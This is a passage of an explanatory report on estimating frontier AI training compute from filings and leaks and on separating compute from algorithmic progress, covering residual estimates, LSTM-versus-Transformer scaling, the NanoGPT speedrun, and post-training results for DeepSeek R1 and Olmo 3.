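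Sources also differ on MiniMax's total. Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve months, while Epoch AI's breakdown gives $142 million for the last nine of them. If the nine-month figure is right, the twelve-month total must be higher. If spending was even, it would be about $190 million, and the final run's share would be closer to 17% than 23%.

The shares also measure spending, not operations. Chips do less useful arithmetic per hour in experiments than in a final run, because jobs fail, wait and need debugging. If final runs took 10% of spending at 30% utilisation, and everything else ran at 10% utilisation, final runs would account for a quarter of the FLOP. The runs that people usually mean when they talk about the cost of a model would still be a minority of the computing.

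It is hard to credit a gain to one run, because OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on final runs, and it learned from some of that work which final runs were worth doing. A comparison of the final runs of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 leaves out most of the R&D spending, and it isn't obvious how to divide that spending between models. If a company spends $900 million on experiments and then trains three models for $100 million each, dividing the experiments equally gives a cost of $400 million per model. Charging them all to the first model gives costs of $1 billion, $100 million and $100 million. Nothing about the models makes either split the right one, and the same is true of splitting the joint points between RL and long reasoning.

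A company that uses a small share of its R&D compute for final training runs can also surprise outsiders. If the share is 10%, the company can triple the size of its next run without buying more chips by cutting back on experiments. It could instead double its research budget and keep its final runs the same size. Growth in total spending is therefore weak evidence about the growth of any particular run.

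Companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn which ideas work from other companies' papers, from rumours, or by training on the output of stronger models. MiniMax fits this explanation. Its share seems the highest of the three, and Anthropic accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is about the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies with wide error bars too few to settle the matter, which seems right, especially if MiniMax's true figure is lower than 23%.

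### What the 2026 filings add

Denain and Wu hoped that further share sales would bring better data. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October. Companies file this form with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic can still amend this preliminary version, but a company is legally liable for false statements in such a filing. Investor presentations that journalists have seen are weaker evidence.

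Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It was $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone, according to the investment research firm Sacra. The expense for all of 2023 was $433 million. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You compares Anthropic's fourfold annual growth with about threefold at OpenAI.

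Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that, by an estimate, less than a third of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went on serving customers, and that most went on R&D. The share spent on final training runs is still unknown, so outsiders have to assume one based on another company's. If $6 billion went on R&D and final runs took 10% of it, as at OpenAI in 2024, the $600 million would rent 300 million H100-hours at $2 each, enough for about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation. If final runs took 23%, as Epoch estimates for MiniMax, the total would be about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

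Nesov's guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5 would fit within either budget. This is weak support for the guess, because the budget has to cover every model Anthropic trained in that half-year, and some of Fable 5's training may have happened earlier. Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, which may do more operations per dollar than rented H100s.

Spending became a less reliable measure of computing power during 2026. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed the fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. Part of the increase in spending therefore went to higher prices, so converting all of it into chips at the old rate would overestimate the number of chips.

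Anthropic's computing commitments for future years are even less informative about existing models. They total up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), presumably because the two count different contracts. Anthropic hasn't received most of this computing yet, and customers will use some of it.

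Suppliers' filings can fill gaps in a customer's. Months before Anthropic's S-1 became public, SpaceX's filing reportedly disclosed a contract under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) for computing from xAI, the AI company that SpaceX owns. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) used the contract to help reconstruct Anthropic's finances. A supplier's filing can show that a customer is buying a lot of computing capacity, but not whether the customer will use it for pretraining, RL or answering users.

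The figures in all these accounts cover expenses for a quarter or a half-year, but an outsider trying to explain a capability gain needs to know how many chip-hours went into one model and how they were divided between pretraining and RL. Filings have made total expenses much more certain, but outsiders still have to guess at that division.

Comparing companies by their ratio of revenue to compute doesn't avoid this problem. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when customers buy a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and OpenAI books only its cut. Anthropic would therefore look better than OpenAI on this ratio even if the two companies ran identical businesses.

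### Weighing leaks and staff remarks

Leaks can supply the details that filings omit, but they vary enormously in quality. Four things help in judging one.

- **Access.** Would the source have seen the number? An engineer on the training run would, and a chip supplier might know the size of the cluster but not the dataset.
- **Interest.** Does the source gain if people believe it? A company raising money may want to look large, while one defending its margins may want to look efficient.
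- **Precision.** Does the claim contain enough detail to be wrong? Several linked numbers can contradict each other, whereas "much bigger than the last one" can hardly fail.
- **Independent confirmation.** Has anyone with separate access reached the same figure? Ten articles that repeat one source count as one source.

The precision of a leak needs the most care, because a person inventing one can add as many digits as they like. Detail makes a leak more credible only when someone can check it.

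The 2023 leak about GPT-4 does well on most of these. In July of that year, four months after OpenAI released the model, SemiAnalysis published what it said were the model's specifications: about 1.8 trillion parameters in a mixture of 16 experts, a training cost of $63 million, and the token and chip counts that outsiders used to make two estimates of GPT-4's training compute. SemiAnalysis did not name its sources, so readers could not judge their access. It also sells subscriptions, which gives it a reason to publish striking claims but also a reason to protect its reputation. The claims were precise, and the two compute estimates agree, though they may not be independent.

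The programmer George Hotz had already said on a podcast in June that GPT-4 consisted of eight models of 220 billion parameters each, which gives nearly the same total with a different structure. He may have heard it from the same people, so his account added only a little support. Better evidence came in March 2024, when Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told an audience that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia supplied the chips, so it had its own way of knowing. OpenAI has not confirmed the parameter count, but later evidence has supported it. Outsiders have had less opportunity to check the token count and the number of chips.

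The leaked cost is lower than the one OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, implied in April 2023, when he was asked whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million and replied that it had cost more. They could both be right, because SemiAnalysis counted only the final run, at a low rent of about $1 per chip-hour, and Altman didn't say what his cost included. Altman certainly had access to the real cost, but he gave no upper limit either, so an outsider can learn very little about the size of the run from his remark.

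An earlier claim about the same model was badly wrong. In 2021 Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. His information was second-hand and came well before OpenAI trained the model, so at best he was describing a plan. He also had a commercial interest, since Cerebras sells unusually large chips for training very large models. The claim was a single round number that nobody could check. It spread widely in late 2022 through a picture of a small circle for GPT-3 beside an enormous one for GPT-4, but this added no new source. Altman dismissed the claim in January 2023, and if the later figure is right, it was about 55 times too high.

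Anthropic's S-1 allows a cleaner test of leaked numbers, because the official ones came out months later. According to Research & Development World, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic had told investors it made $4.8 billion in revenue in the first quarter and expected $10.9 billion in the second. INDmoney, an investment platform, gives the reported compute cost as 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter, with 56 cents expected in the second.

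The first-quarter figures imply $3.4 billion of compute. Subtracting them from the half-year totals in the filing leaves $11.5 billion of revenue and $5.5 billion of compute for the second quarter. That is a revenue-to-compute ratio of 2.07, close to Sacra's 2.08, so the leaked first-quarter results were accurate and the people who passed them on had good access to past results. The second-quarter forecast was less accurate, since even Anthropic could only guess at the next quarter. Revenue was about 5% higher than forecast, and compute cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue instead of 56.

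A similar check partly supports a leak about Anthropic's 2025 finances. *The Information* reported in December 2025 that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training that year, and gave a profit margin from which Epoch AI worked out another $2.7 billion for serving customers, bringing the total to $6.8 billion. According to Sacra, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025, so the leak implies about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is between the $2.0 billion of the quarter before and the $3.4 billion of the quarter after. The total is therefore probably about right, but the check can't show whether $4.1 billion of it went on training.

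## Algorithmic progress as the part that compute does not explain

Even if outsiders knew the exact training compute of two successive models, they would not know how much of the improvement came from the extra compute, because developers usually change their methods and data too. Outsiders can rarely observe better methods directly, so researchers estimate how much improvement the extra compute should have produced and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress.

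*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this measure of algorithmic progress to the Solow residual, which economists have long used to estimate technological progress. The Solow residual is the part of economic growth left over after counting growth in labour and capital. A residual contains everything the researcher did not count, so "algorithmic progress" in this sense includes better data, more careful tuning and measurement error.

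Errors in compute estimates carry over into estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose a new model improves on the last one by as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have achieved. If outsiders estimate that the developer used four times as much compute, they credit algorithms with a factor of three. If the developer actually used only twice as much, the correct factor is six.

### Compute-equivalent gain

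The usual unit for these comparisons is the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defined it as the extra training compute that would improve performance by the same amount as a given technique. The paper applied it to techniques added after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but it works equally well for a new network design.

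Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a more exact definition. Take an old training method A and a new one B. The compute-equivalent gain is the function f for which

A with compute C performs as well as B with compute C / f(C).

If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²³, the gain is a factor of 4. The definition allows the gain to be different at other scales. Most earlier work assumed it was the same at every scale, and the main dispute about algorithmic progress is over that assumption.

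### The standard decomposition

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts, and began with a known relationship between a model's loss L, its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods multiply the effective size of both N and D by a constant factor each year, so that a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and data. They estimated those factors from the 231 models. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

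"Algorithmic progress in language models" compared about 90 versions of its equation and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold improvement per year, usually rounded to 3.

Training compute for notable models has meanwhile grown about 4.1 times a year. Effective compute therefore grew about 4.1 × 3 ≈ 12 times a year. Because the two factors multiply, researchers divide the credit using logarithms:

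compute's share = ln 4.1 / (ln 4.1 + ln 3) = 1.41 / (1.41 + 1.10) ≈ 56%.

The other 44% goes to algorithms. The confidence interval alone moves compute's share between 43% and 71%.

Ho and colleagues got a similar split over a longer period. They estimated that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a million times. Compute therefore accounts for 58% of the combined growth on a log scale. They also used Shapley values to divide the fall in loss between particular pairs of models, and there scaling accounted for 60 to 95%. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a saving of even 10,000 times.

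### Why the residual is fragile

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress can vary enormously with the level of performance chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), an earlier study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu, found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, which is about a 3-fold reduction a year. The compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months, which would be roughly a 250,000-fold reduction a year. Few models had reached 88%, and a short run of rapid improvements there is weak evidence of the rate over a whole year.

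Fitting one equation to all the models, as Ho and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the estimate can still be biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that companies decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If companies with better methods also train on more data, the equation attributes to data some of the progress that came from methods. If they use less data because their methods are better, it attributes too much to methods. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

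Some evidence suggests that estimates of algorithmic progress are too high. In controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed, the exponent β on data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit put it near 0.04. An exponent that low makes extra data look nearly useless, so more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. Whitfill's first guess is that this overstates the exponential growth rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. Correcting for that would reduce an estimate of 3 times a year to 1.13 times a year and raise compute's share from 56% to 92%. The two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data, but Anson Ho has since called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

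A more recent residual estimate depends heavily on the compute figures. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models that were not trained to reason at length. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release date and developer. They estimated that algorithmic progress shared across the field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. But they concluded that compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, because the training compute of the best model in their data had grown nearly 5,000-fold.

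That growth runs from Meta's Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and both endpoints are questionable. When Meta released Llama 2, GPT-4 was already out and had used about 25 times as much compute. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside guess of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 20 times the midpoint of Epoch AI's hardware estimate. If they had used Epoch's figure with the same slope, compute would account for about three-quarters of the rise in the score, whereas they found that it accounted for more than all of it. When they repeated the analysis without such guesses, compute was still the largest factor.

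### Testing the inventions one at a time

We can't tell from a residual which inventions produced it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out by testing the inventions directly. They took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

The individual gains were small. Rescaling the network's internal values before each main step of its calculation, rather than after, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Replacing an older rule for adjusting parameters with the now-standard one reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44. Changing how the learning rate varies during training made less than a 5% difference.

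The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separately measured gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to Transformers, gives 21.7 times, but Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of only 7.9 times when they compared the complete modern model with an LSTM. Similarly, when they undid four of the changes made since 2017, the separate effects multiplied to a predicted 3.55-fold loss, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. They attribute this to the parts of a modern model being suited to each other, like the parts of a car. Someone who put a Model T engine into a modern car would get worse performance than the original Model T, and would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

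For improvements they couldn't test, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other research: 2 times for mixtures of experts, about 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the gains they did test, these come to about 76 times, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Their explanation for most of the gap is that some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. An LSTM reads text in order and carries what it has read forward in a memory of fixed size. It was a standard design for language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, up to 20 to 30 million parameters, and fitted each family to

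loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the unavoidable loss. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so Transformers improve faster as compute grows. Transformers without the later changes had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as modern ones. Those later changes therefore seem to help about equally at any size.

To reach the same loss, a Transformer needs compute proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 0.72, which is the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 divided by the Transformer's 0.093. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in that compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at an easy loss target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extrapolating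 to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

The other invention that depends on scale is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The two rules give similar results for small models and very different ones for large models.

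Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 level on the trend line for notable models. In this extrapolation, the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

This total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. The gap is larger than it looks because the 3,360 covers eleven years from 2012, while their figure covers only nine years from 2014. The total implies a gain of 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 for Ho and colleagues. Over eleven years, that difference would compound to a gap of more than 25 times.

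The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues are also extrapolating about five orders of magnitude past their data. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed where they had measurements, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The finding that Transformers gain more from scale seems fairly solid, but the size of the gain in 2023 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

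### Moving credit back to compute

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer invented nothing and trained the same kind of modern mixture-of-experts Transformer with 4.1 times as much compute each year, the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year. Its efficiency relative to a Transformer without mixture-of-experts would stay about twice as high.

Although the developer changed only compute, a researcher who used the LSTM as the reference would report algorithmic progress of 1.63 times a year and credit compute with 74% of the growth in effective compute.

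The same correction applies to the historical figures. With algorithmic efficiency growing 2.1-fold a year, the standard decomposition attributes 66% of the growth to compute and 34% to algorithms. If we also attribute to compute the 88% of algorithmic gains that depend on scale, its share rises to 96%.

Giving compute 96% of the credit is an extreme, because more compute could not have produced these gains without the Transformer. Compute and algorithms share the credit, as RL and long reasoning did in the toy model. Splitting the scale-dependent gains evenly between them gives compute 81%, but an even split is as arbitrary here as it was in the toy model.

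The source of algorithmic gains matters for forecasts. If algorithms improve threefold each year regardless of compute, progress would continue quickly after companies stopped building larger clusters. But if most of the measured gain comes from using old inventions at larger scale, that gain would mostly stop too. Finding new methods may also need large runs. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to discover and check.

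*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises a reasonable objection to this pessimistic forecast. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do. The historical record doesn't show whether they would, since leading developers have never had to work for long with a fixed amount of compute.

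In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a likelier explanation than scale for that period's gains.

### Estimates from the capabilities index

Most of the estimates so far measure how well a model predicts text, which is some distance from what users care about. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues used their combined capability score instead. They assumed that

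capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, they needed models that differ in compute but not in method. They found three suitable families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so doubling compute adds about 0.12 to the score.

With k fixed, they calculated b for every other model and measured how fast it rose. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, which corresponds to a roughly sixfold compute saving each year (e^(0.297 / 0.168)). Among the models with the highest b at each date, the saving was roughly ninefold. It makes sense that this figure is higher, because a small model can have excellent algorithms without being near the top of the index.

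Both results depend on twelve models from one company. The LLaMA 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies that algorithms improve by a factor of 4 a year at the capability frontier. LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies a factor of 20, because the equation attributes more of the gains to algorithms when compute seems to help less. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year for the most capable models and 3 to 40 for the most efficient ones. If compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, the first range implies that compute's share of the gains is between 27% and 100%.

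Ho and colleagues also estimated k from every model with a known compute figure, which gave estimates of algorithmic progress of 2.7 and 3.5 times a year. This uses far more data, but newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the estimate of k includes some of the gains that came from algorithms. All these versions assume that k stays constant as methods improve, which the LSTM experiments contradict. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this assumption.

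A simpler approach is to look for models that match an earlier model's score with less compute. Across ten overlapping bands of capability, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The range is so wide because models released close together can differ greatly in training compute. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar capability and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year.

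*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI-safety non-profit MIRI, used a similar method on models from 2023 to 2025. The median compute saving was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave some capability levels more weight was 60-fold. These figures include gains from post-training. They measure how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after another developer has reached it. The leading company has no stronger model to distil from, so its own rate of progress could differ.

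The table shows what each estimate would imply if training compute grew 4.1 times a year throughout.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Compute's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, loss, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 66% |
| Ho and colleagues, loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 56% |
| ECI, most capable models | 6× | 44% |
| ECI, most efficient models | 9× | 39% |
| MIRI, catching up, median | 16× | 34% |

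Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress, including post-training, is about 10× per year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a way to measure improvements in method directly rather than as a residual. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as fast as they can. The model has about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Because the data, the chips and the target never change, any improvement must come from the method.

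METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. That is about 6.5 times a year, more than double the standard estimate.

But much of the speedup came from catching up on years of published improvements that the starting code lacked. METR sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. Gundlach's post on the contest, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, therefore spreads the roughly thirtyfold gain over the seven years from 2019, which gives about 1.6 times a year. Almost all of the gain came from doing fewer operations, and running the chips more efficiently added only about 10%.

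The speedrun rate is very close to the 1.58× a year that Gundlach gets from his group's experiments for runs of around 10¹⁸ FLOP. The agreement is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun rate implies 6.77×.

The contest is a poor guide to frontier training. Contestants can tune their settings to one model, one dataset and one target. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the winning tricks are unlikely to work at larger sizes. Gains were slightly bigger for small models, although they looked similar up to 1.5 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger and often use a mixture-of-experts design. The records also leave out failed attempts, so they don't show how much work each gain took.

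Some ideas from the contest do transfer to large models. One of the earliest records introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and developers later used it to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But the contest filters out the kind of invention that mattered most in the LSTM experiments, because an idea that slowed down a model with 124 million parameters would not set a record, even if it sped up a model a thousand times larger.

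## Open models as experiments on post-training

Open-weight models allow controlled experiments on post-training, as the NanoGPT speedrun does on pretraining. If a developer releases the base model as well as the finished one, anyone can test both, or apply different post-training to the same base. Every version shares the same pretraining, so pretraining can't explain any difference in their results. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison for closed models, because the base versions stay private.

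Researchers can learn more from an open model when its developer also publishes copies saved after each stage of post-training, because they can then find out which stage changed the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six open base models with their post-trained versions. It includes models from the OLMo and Apertus families because their developers published the training data and, for three of the base models, the copies from each stage.

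### DeepSeek's R1 and its base

DeepSeek built both V3 and R1 on the same base model, V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes another model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to V3-Base without first fine-tuning it on examples. R1-Zero is the cleaner experiment because only RL separates it from V3-Base.

At each training step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 problems, mostly in maths, coding, science and logic, and reasons at length before giving a final answer. A program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the code on test cases. It gives points for a correct answer and for the required format. The training software then scores each answer against the other attempts at the same problem:

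advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16.

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far one step can change the model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With this kind of RL, the model can therefore learn only from problems it already solves some of the time.

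The run used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. That is 3.6% of the 2.78 million chip-hours that DeepSeek used for V3-Base, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The run's share of arithmetic operations was smaller. DeepSeek trained on about 5.3 million answers, capped at 32,768 tokens each, then at 65,536 for the last fifth of the run. If every answer had reached the cap, generating and training on them would have taken about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of V3-Base's pretraining. With a more realistic 10,000 tokens per answer, the share would be about 0.5%.

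The table gives scores in per cent. The first figure in the AIME row is R1-Zero's score at the start of RL.

| Benchmark | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | not reported | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | not reported | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
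| MMLU-Pro (harder multiple choice) | 64.4 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

Reinforcement learning added 62 points to the DeepSeek model's score on AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, but less than 2 points on MMLU. It also made the model worse at following instructions. Some of the AIME gain came from longer answers, since both the score and the answer length jumped when DeepSeek raised the cap on length.

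V3 is a misleading baseline for R1 because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an R1-series model. V3 therefore already had some of the skill that the comparison is supposed to measure. R1 beats V3 by 41 points on AIME, while R1-Zero scores 62 points above the base model all three share.

DeepSeek made R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with another 1,700 steps of RL. The score on AIME, a maths competition, was 59.0% after the first stage, 74.0% after the second and 78.1% after the third. The last stage added only 1.7 points on AIME but 25 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general writing and question answering. Someone who saw only the last stage would conclude that RL does almost nothing for maths, although the first round of RL added 15 points on AIME.

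The results also depended heavily on the base model. Guo and colleagues first tried pure RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Both models' answers grew longer and more repetitive, but neither model improved meaningfully on AIME. Base models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters all made substantial gains. In the terms of the toy model, RL adds more when the base is better, so no single number describes its contribution.

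DeepSeek also compared two ways of post-training the same 32-billion-parameter base, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. More than 10,000 steps of RL brought it to 47.0% on AIME, while fine-tuning on R1's answers, without RL, brought it to 72.6%. The second method relied on RL that DeepSeek had already done on a much larger model, and the smaller model's compute total would not include that RL.

### Olmo and Tülu

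DeepSeek published its method and parameters but not its data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes everything for its Olmo models, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage of post-training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on 2.25 million examples. The second is preference tuning, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. The third is RL, which Ai2 first stopped after 750 steps and later continued to 2,300, releasing the result as Olmo 3.1.

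| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (complex instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

RL contributed far less to Olmo 3's maths ability than to R1-Zero's. It added 7 points on AIME 2025, where the model already scored 66% before preference tuning or RL. The reason is probably the fine-tuning data, which consisted largely of worked reasoning by R1 and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. The resulting gain would be counted under fine-tuning in a stage-by-stage table, although much of it came from the RL that other companies used to train those models.

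Ai2 ran the extra 1,550 steps of the same RL training for 21 days on 224 H100s. This took about 113,000 chip-hours, roughly 12% of what the main pretraining phase took. The model's scores rose by 5.6 points on AIME 2025 and 20.5 on IFBench, while its scores on programming and factual recall stayed flat or fell slightly. Ai2 stopped because it ran short of compute, and the scores had not fully levelled off.

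In one experiment in the series, Ettinger and colleagues found that fine-tuning Olmo further on answers from Qwen3 32B made it worse. When they instead paired the same kind of answers with much poorer ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and trained Olmo to prefer the better answer in each pair, its scores rose. Outsiders who knew which data Ai2 had used, but not the training method, could not have predicted whether the model would improve.

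Other researchers can now run experiments on these models that Ai2 did not plan. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 Olmo 3 models descended from one 7-billion-parameter base, six of which went straight from the base to RL. The study also runs the reasoning models with their reasoning switched off, which separates what training changed in the parameters from what the model gains by writing out its reasoning. These comparisons fill in cells of the two-ingredient table that outsiders can't fill in for closed models.

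Researchers can also change the base model and keep the test the same. Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 (2026) released in March, combines the Transformer design with layers that carry a running memory. It matched Olmo 3 on MMLU with 49% fewer pretraining tokens. Ai2's other main line, Tülu, starts from other developers' released base models. Ai2 (2025) describes Tülu 3 405B as the first use of a fully open post-training recipe at the largest scale.

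### The best score a base model can reach

Experiments on a few families can't tell us how well a typical base would do with the best post-training available. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate this from about 5,000 existing test results and more than 2,000 new ones. For each amount of pretraining compute C, they look for the score that only 2% of post-trained models beat, and fit the curve

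best reachable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + β log₁₀ C),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses and the other letters are fitted constants. They use the 98th percentile because the very top scores are often flukes.

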